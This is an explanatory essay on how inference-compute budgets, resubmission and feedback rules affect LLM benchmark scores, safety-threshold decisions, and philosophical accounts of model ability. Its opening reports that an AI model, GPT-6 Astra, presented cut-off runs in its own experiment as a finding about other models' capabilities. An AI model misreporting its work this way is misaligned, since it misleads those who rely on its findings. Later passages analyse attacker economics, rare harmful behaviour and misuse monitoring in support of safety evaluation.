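Epoch's test can't show how much of the gap a good verifier would close, because the test is small and open-ended research differs from mathematics in more ways than lacking a verifier. Even without one, Epoch now partly automates basic chart-making in its daily work. Hong and colleagues removed that task from the test because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time.

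## How should ability be measured when it depends on the budget?

GPT-6 Astra gave the models in its experiment too few tokens, then presented the cut-off runs as a finding about what those models could do. Human evaluators can make a milder form of the same mistake. If a test stops every run at a million tokens, a failure may only mean that the model needed more. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), McFadyen, Jorgensen and three colleagues at the British AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how much such limits matter. Of the 61 published sources they checked on the benchmarks they used, 42 gave no token limit.

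The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 from Anthropic, and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 from OpenAI. Each model attempted every task on five benchmarks in ten separate runs. During a run, the model could submit an answer, keep working and submit another, up to 999 times. When the text of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary and continued. A run ended early if another model judged that at least three submissions in a row gave the same answer.

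In five of the ten runs, the model got no feedback beyond a message that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it was told whether each submission was correct, and the run stopped at the first correct one. On the medical benchmark, it was told how many points it had earned.

McFadyen and colleagues added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity tests, in which the models always had feedback. The first has 71 "capture the flag" tasks, where the model must break into a system to find a hidden piece of text. Ten models tried these with up to 50 million tokens per run. The second, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. Five models tried it with up to 100 million tokens.

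### How much larger budgets added

The table shows the average gain from raising each benchmark's usual budget to the largest one tested. Budgets count both the tokens a model reads and those it writes, except for the usual limits for HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam, which count only output. An agent rereads its earlier work at every step, so these totals are much larger than counts of output alone. The last column shows the gain per tenfold increase in the budget.

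| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget | Largest budget | Gain, in points | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions in many fields) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (tasks on a computer's command line) | 86 | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
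| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench Hard (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Scores on TerminalBench rose little in total because its usual budget was already close to the new limit. For each tenfold increase in budget, they rose almost as much as scores on FrontierMath, and all six models were still improving at ten million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a post about the same research, reports a much larger gain on software tasks because it starts from one million tokens instead of the usual budget. Between one million and ten million tokens, the gain on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro was about 25%.

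On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. The models may have lacked medical knowledge that more thinking could not supply, or the setup may have given them no good way to check their work. The FrontierMath result is less certain than it looks, because each of the 12 tasks is worth 8.3 percentage points and the gains varied widely between models. Newer models may also have seen some of the public problems in training.

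The capture-the-flag tasks had the most room for improvement. All ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens, and AISI reports that about 8% of the tasks took at least 10 million tokens to solve. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens.

### Reach, reliability and efficiency

A newer model can score higher because it solves new tasks, because it solves the old ones more often, or because it needs fewer tokens and so finishes within the budget. McFadyen and colleagues measured these separately as reach, reliability and efficiency. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two separate runs. Reliability is the share of runs on those tasks that succeed, and efficiency is the number of output tokens a success takes.

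Requiring two successes excludes most lucky successes. A model that solves a task in 1% of runs has a 0.4% chance of solving it at least twice in ten runs. The rule is a rough version of the Cover@τ measure with a low threshold.

The next table gives the estimated difference between the oldest and the newest model on a task of average difficulty.

| Benchmark | Reach, in points | Reliability, in points | Tokens per success |
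|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | +63.1 | +60.5 | no clear change |
| Capture the flag | +48.8 | +21.8 | −75% |
| TerminalBench | +24.8 | +14.6 | −33% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18.8 | +22.3 | no clear change |
| HealthBench | +9.7 | no clear change | −49% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | +3.5 | +10.2 | −19% |

Reach improved on all six benchmarks, reliability on five and efficiency on four. On FrontierMath, TerminalBench and the capture-the-flag tasks, reach improved most on the hardest tasks, which also tend to need the most tokens. A test with a small budget therefore misses part of the progress between model generations. Despite these average gains, AISI finds that newer models do worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

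### When any correct submission counts

The main scores in this study need careful reading because a run counted as a success if any of its submissions was correct. This rule applied even to runs without feedback, where the model was not told whether a submission was correct and might have replaced a correct one with a wrong one. On HealthBench, where answers earn partial credit, each run received the score of its best submission.

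Letting models resubmit raised scores on all five benchmarks:

| Gain from first submission to best result, in points | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, the models answered about 24% of the questions correctly on their first submission. The share with at least one correct submission rose to about 33% without feedback and about 50% with it. Feedback seems to help mainly by keeping the model searching, since 98% of runs without it ended because the model kept giving the same answer. McFadyen and colleagues had removed the multiple-choice questions, which a model could have solved by trying every option. But a model that is told each time it is wrong can still work through a list of plausible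 answers, and a person with a real question of this kind has nobody to tell the model when it is wrong.

The 9.3-point gain without feedback is not available to a user either, because the grader used the answer key to find the correct submission. A user would have several different answers and wouldn't know which one to believe.

In a second analysis of the runs without feedback, the researchers counted only the first submission or only the last, instead of the best. Success rates fell on most benchmarks. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then made it worse. On SWE-Bench Pro, the last submission did as well as the best, because models that found a correct solution kept it, but the first did 12.7 points worse. The results on larger budgets and on parallel runs held under all three scoring methods. In a small pilot, a language model that chose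 among the submissions recovered much of the loss on some benchmarks.

### One long run or ten short ones

McFadyen and colleagues also compared one run that could use the whole budget with ten independent runs that could each use a tenth of it. The ten runs counted as a success if any of them solved the task.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs | Total budget at which ten runs move ahead |
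|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5 to 10 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9 to 10 million |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23 to 30 million |

The three benchmarks at the bottom involve tool use in which each step builds on earlier ones, so a short run often ends before achieving anything. The newest models also benefited less from fresh starts. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one.

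The two large gains at the top probably overstate the value of parallel runs. Nearly all unsuccessful long runs on those benchmarks ended when the model repeated itself, well before it had used its budget, so ten runs could spend more tokens in practice than one long run. A language model also graded the HealthBench answers, and its scores were noisy: they differed from those of two stronger judges with a standard deviation of 0.24, on a scale where 0.38 counted as a success. McFadyen and colleagues argue that these errors cancel out because they go in both directions equally often, but that holds for an average score, not for the best of ten. If errors of this size were independent, an answer that deserved 0.20 would pass 23% of the time, and at least one of ten such answers would pass 92% of the time.

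### Time horizons at two budgets

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, which is how long people typically need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. AISI measures time horizons on its cybersecurity tasks at a stricter 80% success rate.

The best models had an 80% horizon of about 2 hours at a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours at 50 million. Progress also appeared faster at the larger budget, where the trend in the horizon for models released over the past year was about 60% steeper. AISI had earlier estimated at the smaller budget that horizons doubled every 4.7 months. If that trend were 60% steeper, they would double about every three months.

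A fixed budget has this effect because it cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI found the fewest tokens any agent had needed to succeed on each of 211 software tasks from METR and 78 of its own cybersecurity tasks. This minimum rose with the time a skilled person would take, following a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0. At an exponent of 1, a task that takes a person twice as long needs twice as many tokens. Tasks varied a lot around the trend, and AISI has tested it only in these two fields.

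### Do larger tasks explain the larger budgets?

Longer tasks need more tokens, so Ryan Greenblatt, in his post for Redwood Research, measures the cost of a run as a fraction of what a person would charge for the same task. Suppose a person charges $100 for a one-hour task and $1,000 for a ten-hour task, and a model does the one-hour task for $5 of computation, or 5% of the person's charge. If a new model does the ten-hour task for $50, it uses ten times as many tokens, but the fraction is still 5%. If it needs $500, the fraction rises to 50%, and another tenfold rise would make the model more expensive than the person.

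Greenblatt suspects that most progress in 2025 did not depend on raising this fraction. The gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad was an exception, and probably relied on much more computation relative to the cost of human labor. His graphs use invented data, so they illustrate the distinction but do not test it.

The philosopher Toby Ord replied with real cost curves for METR's tasks in a discussion of the Redwood Research post. He wrote that at low budgets, some models' time horizons seemed to grow as the fifth power of spending, so doubling the budget would multiply the horizon by 32. This steep growth supports treating the early part of the curve separately. But the curves of several OpenAI models crossed, so the newer model was not always cheaper for a task of a given length. Ord had also noticed that the cost at the point of best value could rise from one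 model to the next, even per hour of human work.

Greenblatt replied that these curves show only what an agent had finished when it was cut off. An agent that finishes just before a large budget runs out will appear useless at every smaller budget, although it might have worked differently if it had known the budget was smaller. Ord agreed. The METR curves therefore can't settle how much recent progress depends on spending more.

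In the cybersecurity results, larger tasks seem to explain only part of the increase in budgets. Between AISI's two budgets, the token limit rose twentyfold and the horizon sevenfold, so the limit per hour of human work roughly tripled. This is a crude measure, because models do not use the full limit on most tasks. The runs are still cheap. McFadyen and colleagues list a cost limit of about $80 for earlier runs of up to 100 million tokens on The Last Ones. AISI estimates that the same task would take an expert 20 hours, which would cost $2,000 at $100 an hour.

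### From a single score to a curve

Noam Brown (not the Brown of *Large Language Monkeys*) proposed in *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a talk at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, that evaluators publish performance as a curve against compute, arguing that single numbers hide trends in both capability and safety. He also wanted benchmarks and developers' safety frameworks to account for realistic use with large amounts of compute. McFadyen and colleagues recommend much the same and add that evaluators should state the rules for feedback and resubmission, and compare old and new models over the same wide range of budgets.

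A curve still depends on how the evaluator produces it. McFadyen and colleagues used the method Greenblatt criticised, in which each point shows what the agent had achieved by that stage of a longer run. METR notes that this matches separate runs at each budget only if the agent's behaviour does not depend on what it expects to happen later. Ideally, an evaluator would tell the agent its budget and how its work will be scored. Otherwise, the curve may understate what the model can do with a small budget and so exaggerate the benefit of a large one.

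Decision-makers often want one number all the same. In July 2026, METR published a list of ways to get one from a curve, mostly without recommending any of them. Some use only the agent's curve:

- the score at a fixed cost, which works well if more spending hardly changes the score
- the score where the curve levels off, which does not exist if the curve keeps rising
- the cost of reaching a fixed score, which is useful for tracking prices but has no value for a model that never gets there
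- the gain from each further increase in spending
- the score after subtracting the cost, which requires someone to decide how much a point is worth

Others compare the agent with a person. Suppose that on a task such as making a program faster, an agent's score is the square root of the dollars spent, while a person scores one point for every $100.

| Spent on the agent | Score | Cost of a person for the same score | Person's cost divided by agent's |
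|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10 | $1,000 | 10 |
| $2,500 | 50 | $5,000 | 2 |
| $10,000 | 100 | $10,000 | 1 |
| $40,000 | 200 | $20,000 | 0.5 |

The agent is ten times cheaper than a person in the first row and twice as expensive in the last, and someone could truthfully report either result. METR's expenditure horizon is the largest budget at which the agent does at least as well as the person, here $10,000. The largest saving, $2,500, comes from spending $2,500 on the agent. Beyond that, each further dollar is better spent on the person. METR expects agents to do better at low budgets and people to do better at high budgets on most current tasks. If the agent does better than the person at every budget, the expenditure horizon has no finite value, but the ratio in the last column can still be used.

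For tasks with a right answer, METR describes a simpler measure from a 2025 paper by Erol and colleagues:

cost per correct answer = cost of one attempt / chance that it succeeds

A model that costs $0.10 per attempt and succeeds 2% of the time costs $5 per correct answer on average. A model that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds 80% of the time costs $2.50 per correct answer, so it is cheaper to use even though each attempt costs more.

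The formula holds only if the user can recognise a correct answer for free. If a person must spend $1 of their time checking each attempt, a correct answer costs ($0.10 + $1) / 0.02, or $55, with the first model and $3.75 with the second. If nobody can check the answers, the measure is of little use, because the user doesn't know when to stop paying for attempts.

The expected cost per correct answer has to be calculated separately for each problem. Suppose each attempt costs $1, and a model succeeds 90% of the time on one problem and 1% of the time on another. The expected costs are $1.11 and $100, an average of about $51. Dividing $1 by the average success rate of 45.5% would give $2.20, which is far too low if both problems must be solved. Erol and colleagues extend the measure by choosing the cheapest source of a correct answer for each problem, which may be a human expert.

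### What a safety test has to detect

The most important measure in a safety test depends on who will use the model and how. An attacker who can check results and retry needs only one success. Suppose a model finds a way into a system in 1% of its runs, and each run costs $80. An attacker who tries each result on the system will succeed after 100 runs on average, at a cost of $8,000. With 300 runs, the chance of at least one success is 95%. Now suppose a company uses a model with the same 1% success rate to repair its own systems. If it acts on a single run, it will get a good repair one time in 100. The relevant measure for the attacker is pass@k at an affordable budget, while the company needs reliability, which pass@1 or pass^k measures.

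A safety test with one run per task and a small budget can therefore miss a danger, either by stopping the model before it finishes or by making too few attempts to see a rare success. In AISI's results, the first problem alone cut the measured horizon from 14 hours to 2. Attackers may also be able to afford more later. Fernando Ruiloba Portilla, a fellow at MIRI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given score on one widely used index of benchmarks falls by a factor of about 73 a year. At that rate, a run that costs $7,300 today would cost $100 in a year, though other ways of calculating the trend give very different rates.

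Some rare failures do damage when they happen, without an attacker or anyone else having to pick them out of many attempts. If a model does something harmful in one of every million uses, a billion uses produce about 1,000 cases. Evaluators who ran 10,000 tests would have only a 1% chance of seeing even one. If they saw none, they could be 95% confident only that the rate was below about three in 10,000, which would still allow 300,000 cases in a billion uses. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, they would need about three million runs.

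Longer runs make rare behaviour harder to rule out. If the behaviour has a one in a million chance of occurring at each step, it has about a one in 1,000 chance of occurring in a run of 1,000 steps. Three million runs of that length would be extremely expensive, so developers also have to look for rare behaviour while people are using the model.

AISI is working on two ways to limit the budget needed for capability tests. One is to find a "minimum informative budget" by checking whether the number of tasks a model can solve has stopped rising as the budget grows. The other is to forecast results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. Both are hardest for models that show compute extrapolation, which means they keep improving beyond the amounts of compute used in their training. Tillman expects such models to make dangerous-capability tests much harder.

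### Safety frameworks and compute thresholds

Developers' safety frameworks generally set their thresholds by what a model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, covers severe harm, meaning an event that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* reports that the document treats any one-time test of a model's capabilities as a lower bound. This is the right way to read a test with a limited budget. But a company that has only a lower bound must decide whether to release the model without knowing how much more it could do with 20 times as many tokens.

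That decision became pressing in the summer of 2026. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was revising the framework after its Astra model came close to the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra had met the threshold, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, and ways to exploit them, without a person guiding each step.

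This description mentions tools and access but not a budget or a success rate. For an attacker who can test each exploit, a model that finds a working one once in 1,000 runs may be nearly as useful as a model that finds one every time, so a threshold defined this way should count a rare success if the runs are affordable. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computation. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, monitoring can catch misuse at budgets larger than any tested before release.

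Laws have mostly set thresholds by training compute instead, which regulators can assess without testing the model. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA) of 2025 sets its threshold at 10^26 operations. Neither figure includes the compute later used to answer users' questions. OpenAI keeps a separate document for these laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which says that it depends on the legal compute thresholds and that the *Preparedness Framework* does not.

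In *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, Ord (2025) regards the move towards test-time compute as a new paradigm and examines what it means for rules that limit training compute. One of his worries, as Portilla summarises it, is that a developer could train a model below a threshold and make up the difference with test-time compute. Portilla examined this possibility because MIRI's governance team had proposed an international ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. His analysis does not necessarily reflect MIRI's views.

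He estimates that about 25 times as much test-time compute can make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. He bases this on two token totals for the GPQA science questions, 1.6 million and 111,300, but these differ by a factor of only 14, so the substitution may take less test-time compute than he says. If either rate held over three tenfold cuts, a model trained with 10^24 operations would need roughly 3,000 to 16,000 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10^27.

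Portilla doubts the rate would hold that far, because he found diminishing returns in every period he studied. He concludes that training-compute thresholds are still useful but should allow for the jump in ability that test-time compute can provide. MIRI's data only partly support this. Each curve averages the ten best models at each level of token use, so different models appear at different points along it. Several of the benchmarks also consist of short questions on which scores can't rise much further. AISI's agents were still improving at 50 million tokens on cybersecurity tasks, which matter most for a dangerous-capability test.

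Replacing training compute with test-time compute saves more when the model is run fewer times, because training happens once but every run uses test-time compute. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 operations per token, so a run of 50 million tokens takes about 10^19 operations. Making the run 25 times longer adds 2.4 × 10^20. Training with 10^24 operations instead of 10^25 saves 9 × 10^24, which covers the extra compute for about 37,000 of these longer runs. A company with millions of customers would soon exceed that number, while someone planning a few cyberattacks would not.

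Ord's second worry is that a developer could use large amounts of test-time compute to produce high-quality solutions and train a better model on them without making it larger. Repeating this could raise ability while each training run stayed below the threshold. Portilla found only circumstantial evidence that companies do this. Prices are falling, and developers are training smaller models on more text than is optimal for training alone, which makes the models cheaper to run. Both trends would make such solutions cheaper to produce, but companies may simply want to serve customers at lower cost.

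## Does a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries know the solution?

A developer can take a solution that a model found once in 1,000 attempts and train the model on it, so that the model succeeds often. It is hard to say whether the training taught the model something or the model already knew the solution, because the word "capability" covers three different questions: whether the model can produce a correct solution at all, whether it can tell a correct solution from a wrong one, and whether a user who asks once will probably get a correct one.

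A model that succeeds with probability p = 0.001 can produce a solution, but not dependably. Recognising a solution is a separate ability. People who could never solve a sudoku can still check a finished one, and models can fail to recognise correct answers they have produced. For example, the model that Snell and colleagues trained to revise its answers often changed correct ones into wrong ones. A model or system that recognises correct solutions can become dependable just by trying more times, provided that it almost never accepts a wrong one.

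### A lucky bull's-eye

The philosopher Anthony Kenny argued in the 1970s that doing something once does not prove that you can do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* quotes his example of a hopeless darts player who hits the bull's-eye once in a lifetime and can't repeat it. Kenny also noted that he could pick, on request, a card that was either red or black, but could not pick a red one on request. Similarly, a program that lists every whole number from 0 to 999 is certain to include the right answer to an AIME problem, but it lacks the ability to give that answer.

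In *Chance, Ability, and Control*, Mandelkern (2024) discusses a darts player, Susie, who hits the bull's-eye about once in 1,000 throws, the same rate as our model. He distinguishes general abilities, such as being able to hit bull's-eyes, from specific ones, such as being able to hit one on a particular throw. One lucky hit doesn't prove a general ability. Some philosophers think it does prove a specific one, since Susie did hit the bull's-eye on that throw, but others think an ability requires control, which she lacks.

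Mandelkern argues against the control requirement by asking how likely it is that Susie will be able to hit the bull's-eye at 3 pm. The natural answer is 0.1%. If ability required control, the answer would be zero, because we already know she has no control. People who answer 0.1% might only be thinking of the chance that she will hit it, so Mandelkern supposes there is a 50% chance that she will throw at all. The chance of a hit falls to 0.05%, but the chance that she is able to hit the bull's-eye still seems to be 0.1%.

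*Abilities and Success* proposes, as a compromise, that it is indeterminate whether someone like Susie has the specific ability while the outcome is still open. We don't need to settle this to interpret a benchmark score. Even if every success proves a specific ability, readers of a pass@k score usually want to know about the general ability, and both sides agree that a single success does not prove general ability.

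### Ability as a success rate

Jaster (2020), in *Agents' Abilities*, proposes that a person can do something if she succeeds often enough across the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Her record so far is only evidence of that rate. Researchers can estimate this kind of rate much more directly for a model than for a darts player, who can never repeat a throw under exactly the same conditions. They can give the model the same question 10,000 times with new random draws, but they still have to decide which situations are relevant, since a different prompt or temperature can change the result.

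On Jaster's account, ability comes in degrees, and the context sets how high the rate must be. A model with p = 0.001 has a very low degree of ability, and in most contexts we would say that it can't solve the problem. Jaster also allows for the quality of a performance. In her simplified formula,

overall success rate = (m × reliability) + (n × achievement)

Reliability is the share of relevant situations in which the person does the thing at all, and achievement measures how well she does it. Their respective weights, m and n, depend on what we care about. Achievement is often an average, but Jaster thinks that in some contexts only the best performance counts, such as when we compare two pianists by the best each can play. If we set m to zero and count only the best attempt, a model that finds one perfect proof in 1,000 attempts gets the highest score, roughly as it would under pass@k.

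The current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on abilities includes a general objection to accounts of this kind. It seems odd that whether someone has an ability should depend on the interests of whoever is talking about it. For models, we can avoid this problem by reporting the success rate and letting readers choose their own threshold.

Machine-learning researchers define capability similarly. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a consistent pattern across groups of similar test questions, so failing one question does not show that a capability is missing. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses two thresholds. Below a tiny success rate ε, a problem is practically impossible for the model, and above a higher rate δ, the model has the capability. The threshold δ is meant to separate stable capability from lucky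 guesses. If δ is 0.1, our model falls between the two thresholds, which the paper describes as the frontier of the model's learning.

As with Cover@τ, we can't tell from a threshold on the success rate why a model succeeded. A random guesser on the AIME and a model that occasionally writes a valid proof can both fall below δ, although only the second has done any mathematics.

### What happens when the model tries

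An older tradition, which goes back to David Hume, says that you can do something if you would do it when you tried. A well-known difficulty is the good golfer who misses an easy putt. She tried and failed, so she seems not to meet the definition, but she can certainly make putts like that. For a model that samples its answers, meeting the definition also depends on what counts as one try. Our model would almost certainly fail if a try is a single attempt, but it would succeed 99.3% of the time if a try is 5,000 attempts with a proof checker.

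Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), adapt the conditional to language models. On their account, a model can do X if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X across many questions whenever its output is best explained as directed at X. They say the model is "trying" in such cases, without assuming that models have intentions. Background conditions include the prompt and the sampling method.

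Harding and Sharadin introduce a program called UNIFORM to show why reliability matters. UNIFORM ignores its input and picks every token at random, so it has some chance of producing any text a language model can produce, including any correct answer. They think it still has hardly any abilities.

Reliability is not enough either, because a success can be a coincidence. Suppose a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, then asks for 23 + 34. The model answers 57, which is correct, but it did not need to add anything. To detect such cases, Harding and Sharadin suggest changing the input. If the model is adding, its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign.

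A model with p = 0.001 needs a statistical version of this test, because its answers vary even when the question stays the same. Suppose the answer to a problem is 104, and changing one number in the problem makes it 117. Researchers could sample 10,000 attempts at each version and count how often each answer appears. In idealised form, the expected counts are:

| Cause of the rare successes | 104, original | 117, original | 104, changed | 117, changed |
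|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning | 10 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Remembering the answer | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Guessing from 0 to 999 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

All three models succeed equally often on the original problem, but only the one that reasons gives the new answer more often when the problem changes.

A low success rate can also mean that the model rarely tries. A base model predicts text, so it might continue a mathematics problem with another problem instead of a solution. For any model,

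p = chance that it tries × chance that it succeeds when it tries

if we count only successes that come from trying. One model might try in 1% of its attempts and succeed in 10% of those, while another always tries and succeeds once in 1,000. Both have p = 0.001, but Harding and Sharadin's method discards the attempts in which the model did not try, so it gives them success rates of 10% and 0.1%. They warn that the evidence is weaker if few attempts remain.

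This distinction matters for the dispute over reinforcement learning. If training only gets a base model to attempt the problem, it makes an existing ability easier to use. If it also raises the success rate among real attempts, it has improved the model's competence. Pass@1 combines the two effects, so a higher pass@1 alone doesn't show which one caused the gain.

Their definition needs only one set of background conditions in which the model does well, but the model must succeed on many questions under those same conditions. The random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws, is one of the conditions. Requiring many successes largely prevents someone from meeting the definition by choosing a seed that happens to produce a right answer. If the model has a 0.001 chance of solving each of ten problems, only about one seed in 10^30 would produce correct answers to all ten.

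### Knowing how and knowing that

The philosopher Gilbert Ryle's *The Concept of Mind* (1949) is the usual source for the view that knowing how to do something is having the ability to do it. On this view, whether our model knows how to solve the problem depends on which account of ability is right. Ludușan's *Knowledge-How, Ability, and Counterfactual Success* (2020) defends a statistical interpretation of Katherine Hawley's related proposal, which bases knowing how on whether a person would succeed.

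Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson disagree with Ryle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they think that knowing how to do something means knowing, of some way of doing it, that it is a way for you to do it. On this view, a model could have an ability without the knowledge. The imaginary model that rarely picks the right approach to an open problem without a hint is an example. It can carry out the approach, but it behaves as if it doesn't know that this is the approach to use, which is the fact a hint supplies.

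Knowing that an answer is right requires more than giving the right answer. If someone guesses that the answer is 104 and happens to be correct, most philosophers would deny that the person knew it. Many of them explain this with a safety condition, which requires that the belief could not easily have been false. A correct mathematical answer could never have been false, so in mathematics the condition has to apply to the method, and we ask how often the same method would have led to a false belief. A strict version of the condition allows no false beliefs in any similar situation, while a looser version allows them if they are rare.

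We can apply the test to the answers a language model submits without settling whether it has beliefs. A single attempt by our model fails both versions, since the same method gives a wrong answer 999 times in 1,000. If the system submits only proofs that Lean accepts, the submitted proof passes both, even though the model is the same. A checker that accepts 5% of wrong answers is not good enough, because at p = 0.001 nearly all the answers it accepts are wrong.

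### How much information does the search add?

One calculation seems to show that the model deserves nearly all the credit for a rare success. Information theory measures a choice in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Picking out one attempt from 1,000 takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. If the solution is 100 tokens long and the model's vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, specifying that exact text takes 100 × log₂ 50,000, or about 1,560 bits. By this calculation, the search supplied only 10 of those bits and the other 1,550 would have come from the model.

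This calculation shows that a thousand attempts would not find a long proof by chance, but it greatly exaggerates what the model contributed to solving the problem. It compares the model with a program that types random tokens and so produces almost nothing but gibberish. Any fluent model does far better than that without solving anything. If a weak model gives the tokens of the solution an average probability of about one in eight, the exact text takes only 3 bits per token, or 300 bits in all. Fluency alone then accounts for about 1,260 of the original 1,560 bits.

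There are also many correct ways to write a solution. Suppose 2^270 different texts would be correct, each about as likely as this one. Having only six or seven acceptable choices for each token would produce that many. The weak model's chance of writing any correct solution is then 2^270 / 2^300, or about one in a billion.

A fairer calculation therefore uses the weak model as the baseline. If it solves the problem with probability q and the better model does so with probability p, then

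bits the better model adds = log₂(p/q)

bits the search adds = log₂(1/p)

With p = 0.001, the search always adds about 10 bits. What the better model adds depends on how hard the problem is for the weak one:

| Weak model's success rate, q | Added by the better model | Added by the search |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0 bits | 10 bits |
| 1 in 2,000 | 1 bit | 10 bits |
| 1 in 1 million | 10 bits | 10 bits |
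| 1 in 1 billion | 20 bits | 10 bits |

In the last row, the better model accounts for two thirds of the result instead of more than 99%. In the first row, it contributes nothing, because the weak model would have done equally well with the same search.

Measuring q is difficult. If the weak model fails 10,000 times in a row, we can be 95% confident only that q is below about 0.0003, so the better model added at least 1.7 bits. To show that the better model added 20 bits, we would need to see the weak model fail about three billion times in a row. The weak model's probability for the successful text is a lower bound on q, because q is the total probability of all correct texts.

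The calculation also can't distinguish reasoning from memory. A model that copied a rare proof from its training data would get as many bits as one that worked the proof out.

### The model or the whole system?

Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the network that assigns probabilities to tokens. They treat the program that draws the tokens as a background condition, though they consider this choice largely conventional. They suggest counting a component as part of the model if every evaluation keeps it fixed. When the surrounding software becomes especially complex, they think it makes sense to treat the whole system as a new model.

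There is a good case for crediting the model, because a proof checker contributes no ideas. The checker would reject everything in a lifetime of random typing, so if the system proves a theorem, the proof came from the model. A better model can also cut the number of attempts from 1,000 to two with the same checker.

If a model succeeds once in 1,000 tries and we remove the checker, the user has 1,000 texts and no way to find the right one. Developers can also build a lot of knowledge into the software that selects an answer. For example, OpenAI's rules for choosing among o1's programs at the informatics olympiad raised the score without changing the model. If a strong language model judges a weak one's attempts, the judge may be solving the problem itself.

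Harding and Sharadin consider a model behind a perfect content filter that blocks every harmful output. The combined system can't produce harmful text, but the model keeps its general ability to do so. Conversely, a verifier can give the system an ability that the model lacks when it works alone. Harding and Sharadin also distinguish what a model can do from what a user can do with it. A user with a proof checker and $10,000 to spend may be able to prove a theorem with a model that can't dependably prove it.

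How to assign credit for a success depends on the decision being made. A customer should look at the system on sale, with its actual compute budget. Anthropic's 84.8% on the GPQA questions, for example, came from a system that no customer could use. Someone assessing the danger of releasing a model's weights should consider the best system that an attacker could build around them. A researcher who wants to know what training did should change only the model and keep everything else fixed.

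### People also try many ideas

Whether a model's failed attempts should count against it seems to depend partly on whether it can tell which attempt succeeded. A mathematician may try 50 approaches before one works, and nobody thinks less of the proof, but she usually recognises the approach that works and publishes only that one. If she submitted all 50 and left the journal to find the right one, we would think much less of her ability.

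A fair comparison between a model and a person is based on their finished answers. A reasoning model's chain of thought can include ideas that it tries and then drops because of a problem. These false starts should count against the model no more than rough notes count against a person. A thousand complete attempts with different final answers are more like a thousand exam papers from the same student.

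People also depend on outside checks. Programmers run their code to see whether it works, and scientists do experiments because they can't tell which hypothesis is true just by thinking. We still say they can write software or make discoveries. A model that uses a proof checker deserves the same treatment, provided we say that its ability requires a checker.

Someone can reliably solve a problem without knowing the solution beforehand. Anyone with enough time can open a three-digit combination lock by trying all 1,000 combinations, but they learn which one is right only when the lock opens. When a model writes proofs for Lean to check, its attempts are far more likely to be right than random text, but it may know as little about which attempt will work as the person trying combinations does.

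A person who opens a combination lock by guessing can remember the combination and open it again at once. A model's network doesn't change when one of its attempts succeeds, so its success rate in a fresh run is still one in a thousand. If the attempt produced a proof, the system can save it and show it to the next user. A developer can also train the model on the proof, which, unlike saving it, changes what the model can do without help.

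### Four cases

The table applies the three questions to four cases. In the second and third, p is 0.001.

| | Produces a correct answer | Recognises it | Gives it dependably |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guesser on the AIME | Rarely | No | No |
| Base model that sometimes reasons soundly, with no selector | Rarely | No | No |
| The same base model with a proof checker | Yes, with enough attempts | Yes | Yes, with enough attempts |
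| Reasoning model that is right 74% of the time | Usually | Partly | On many problems |

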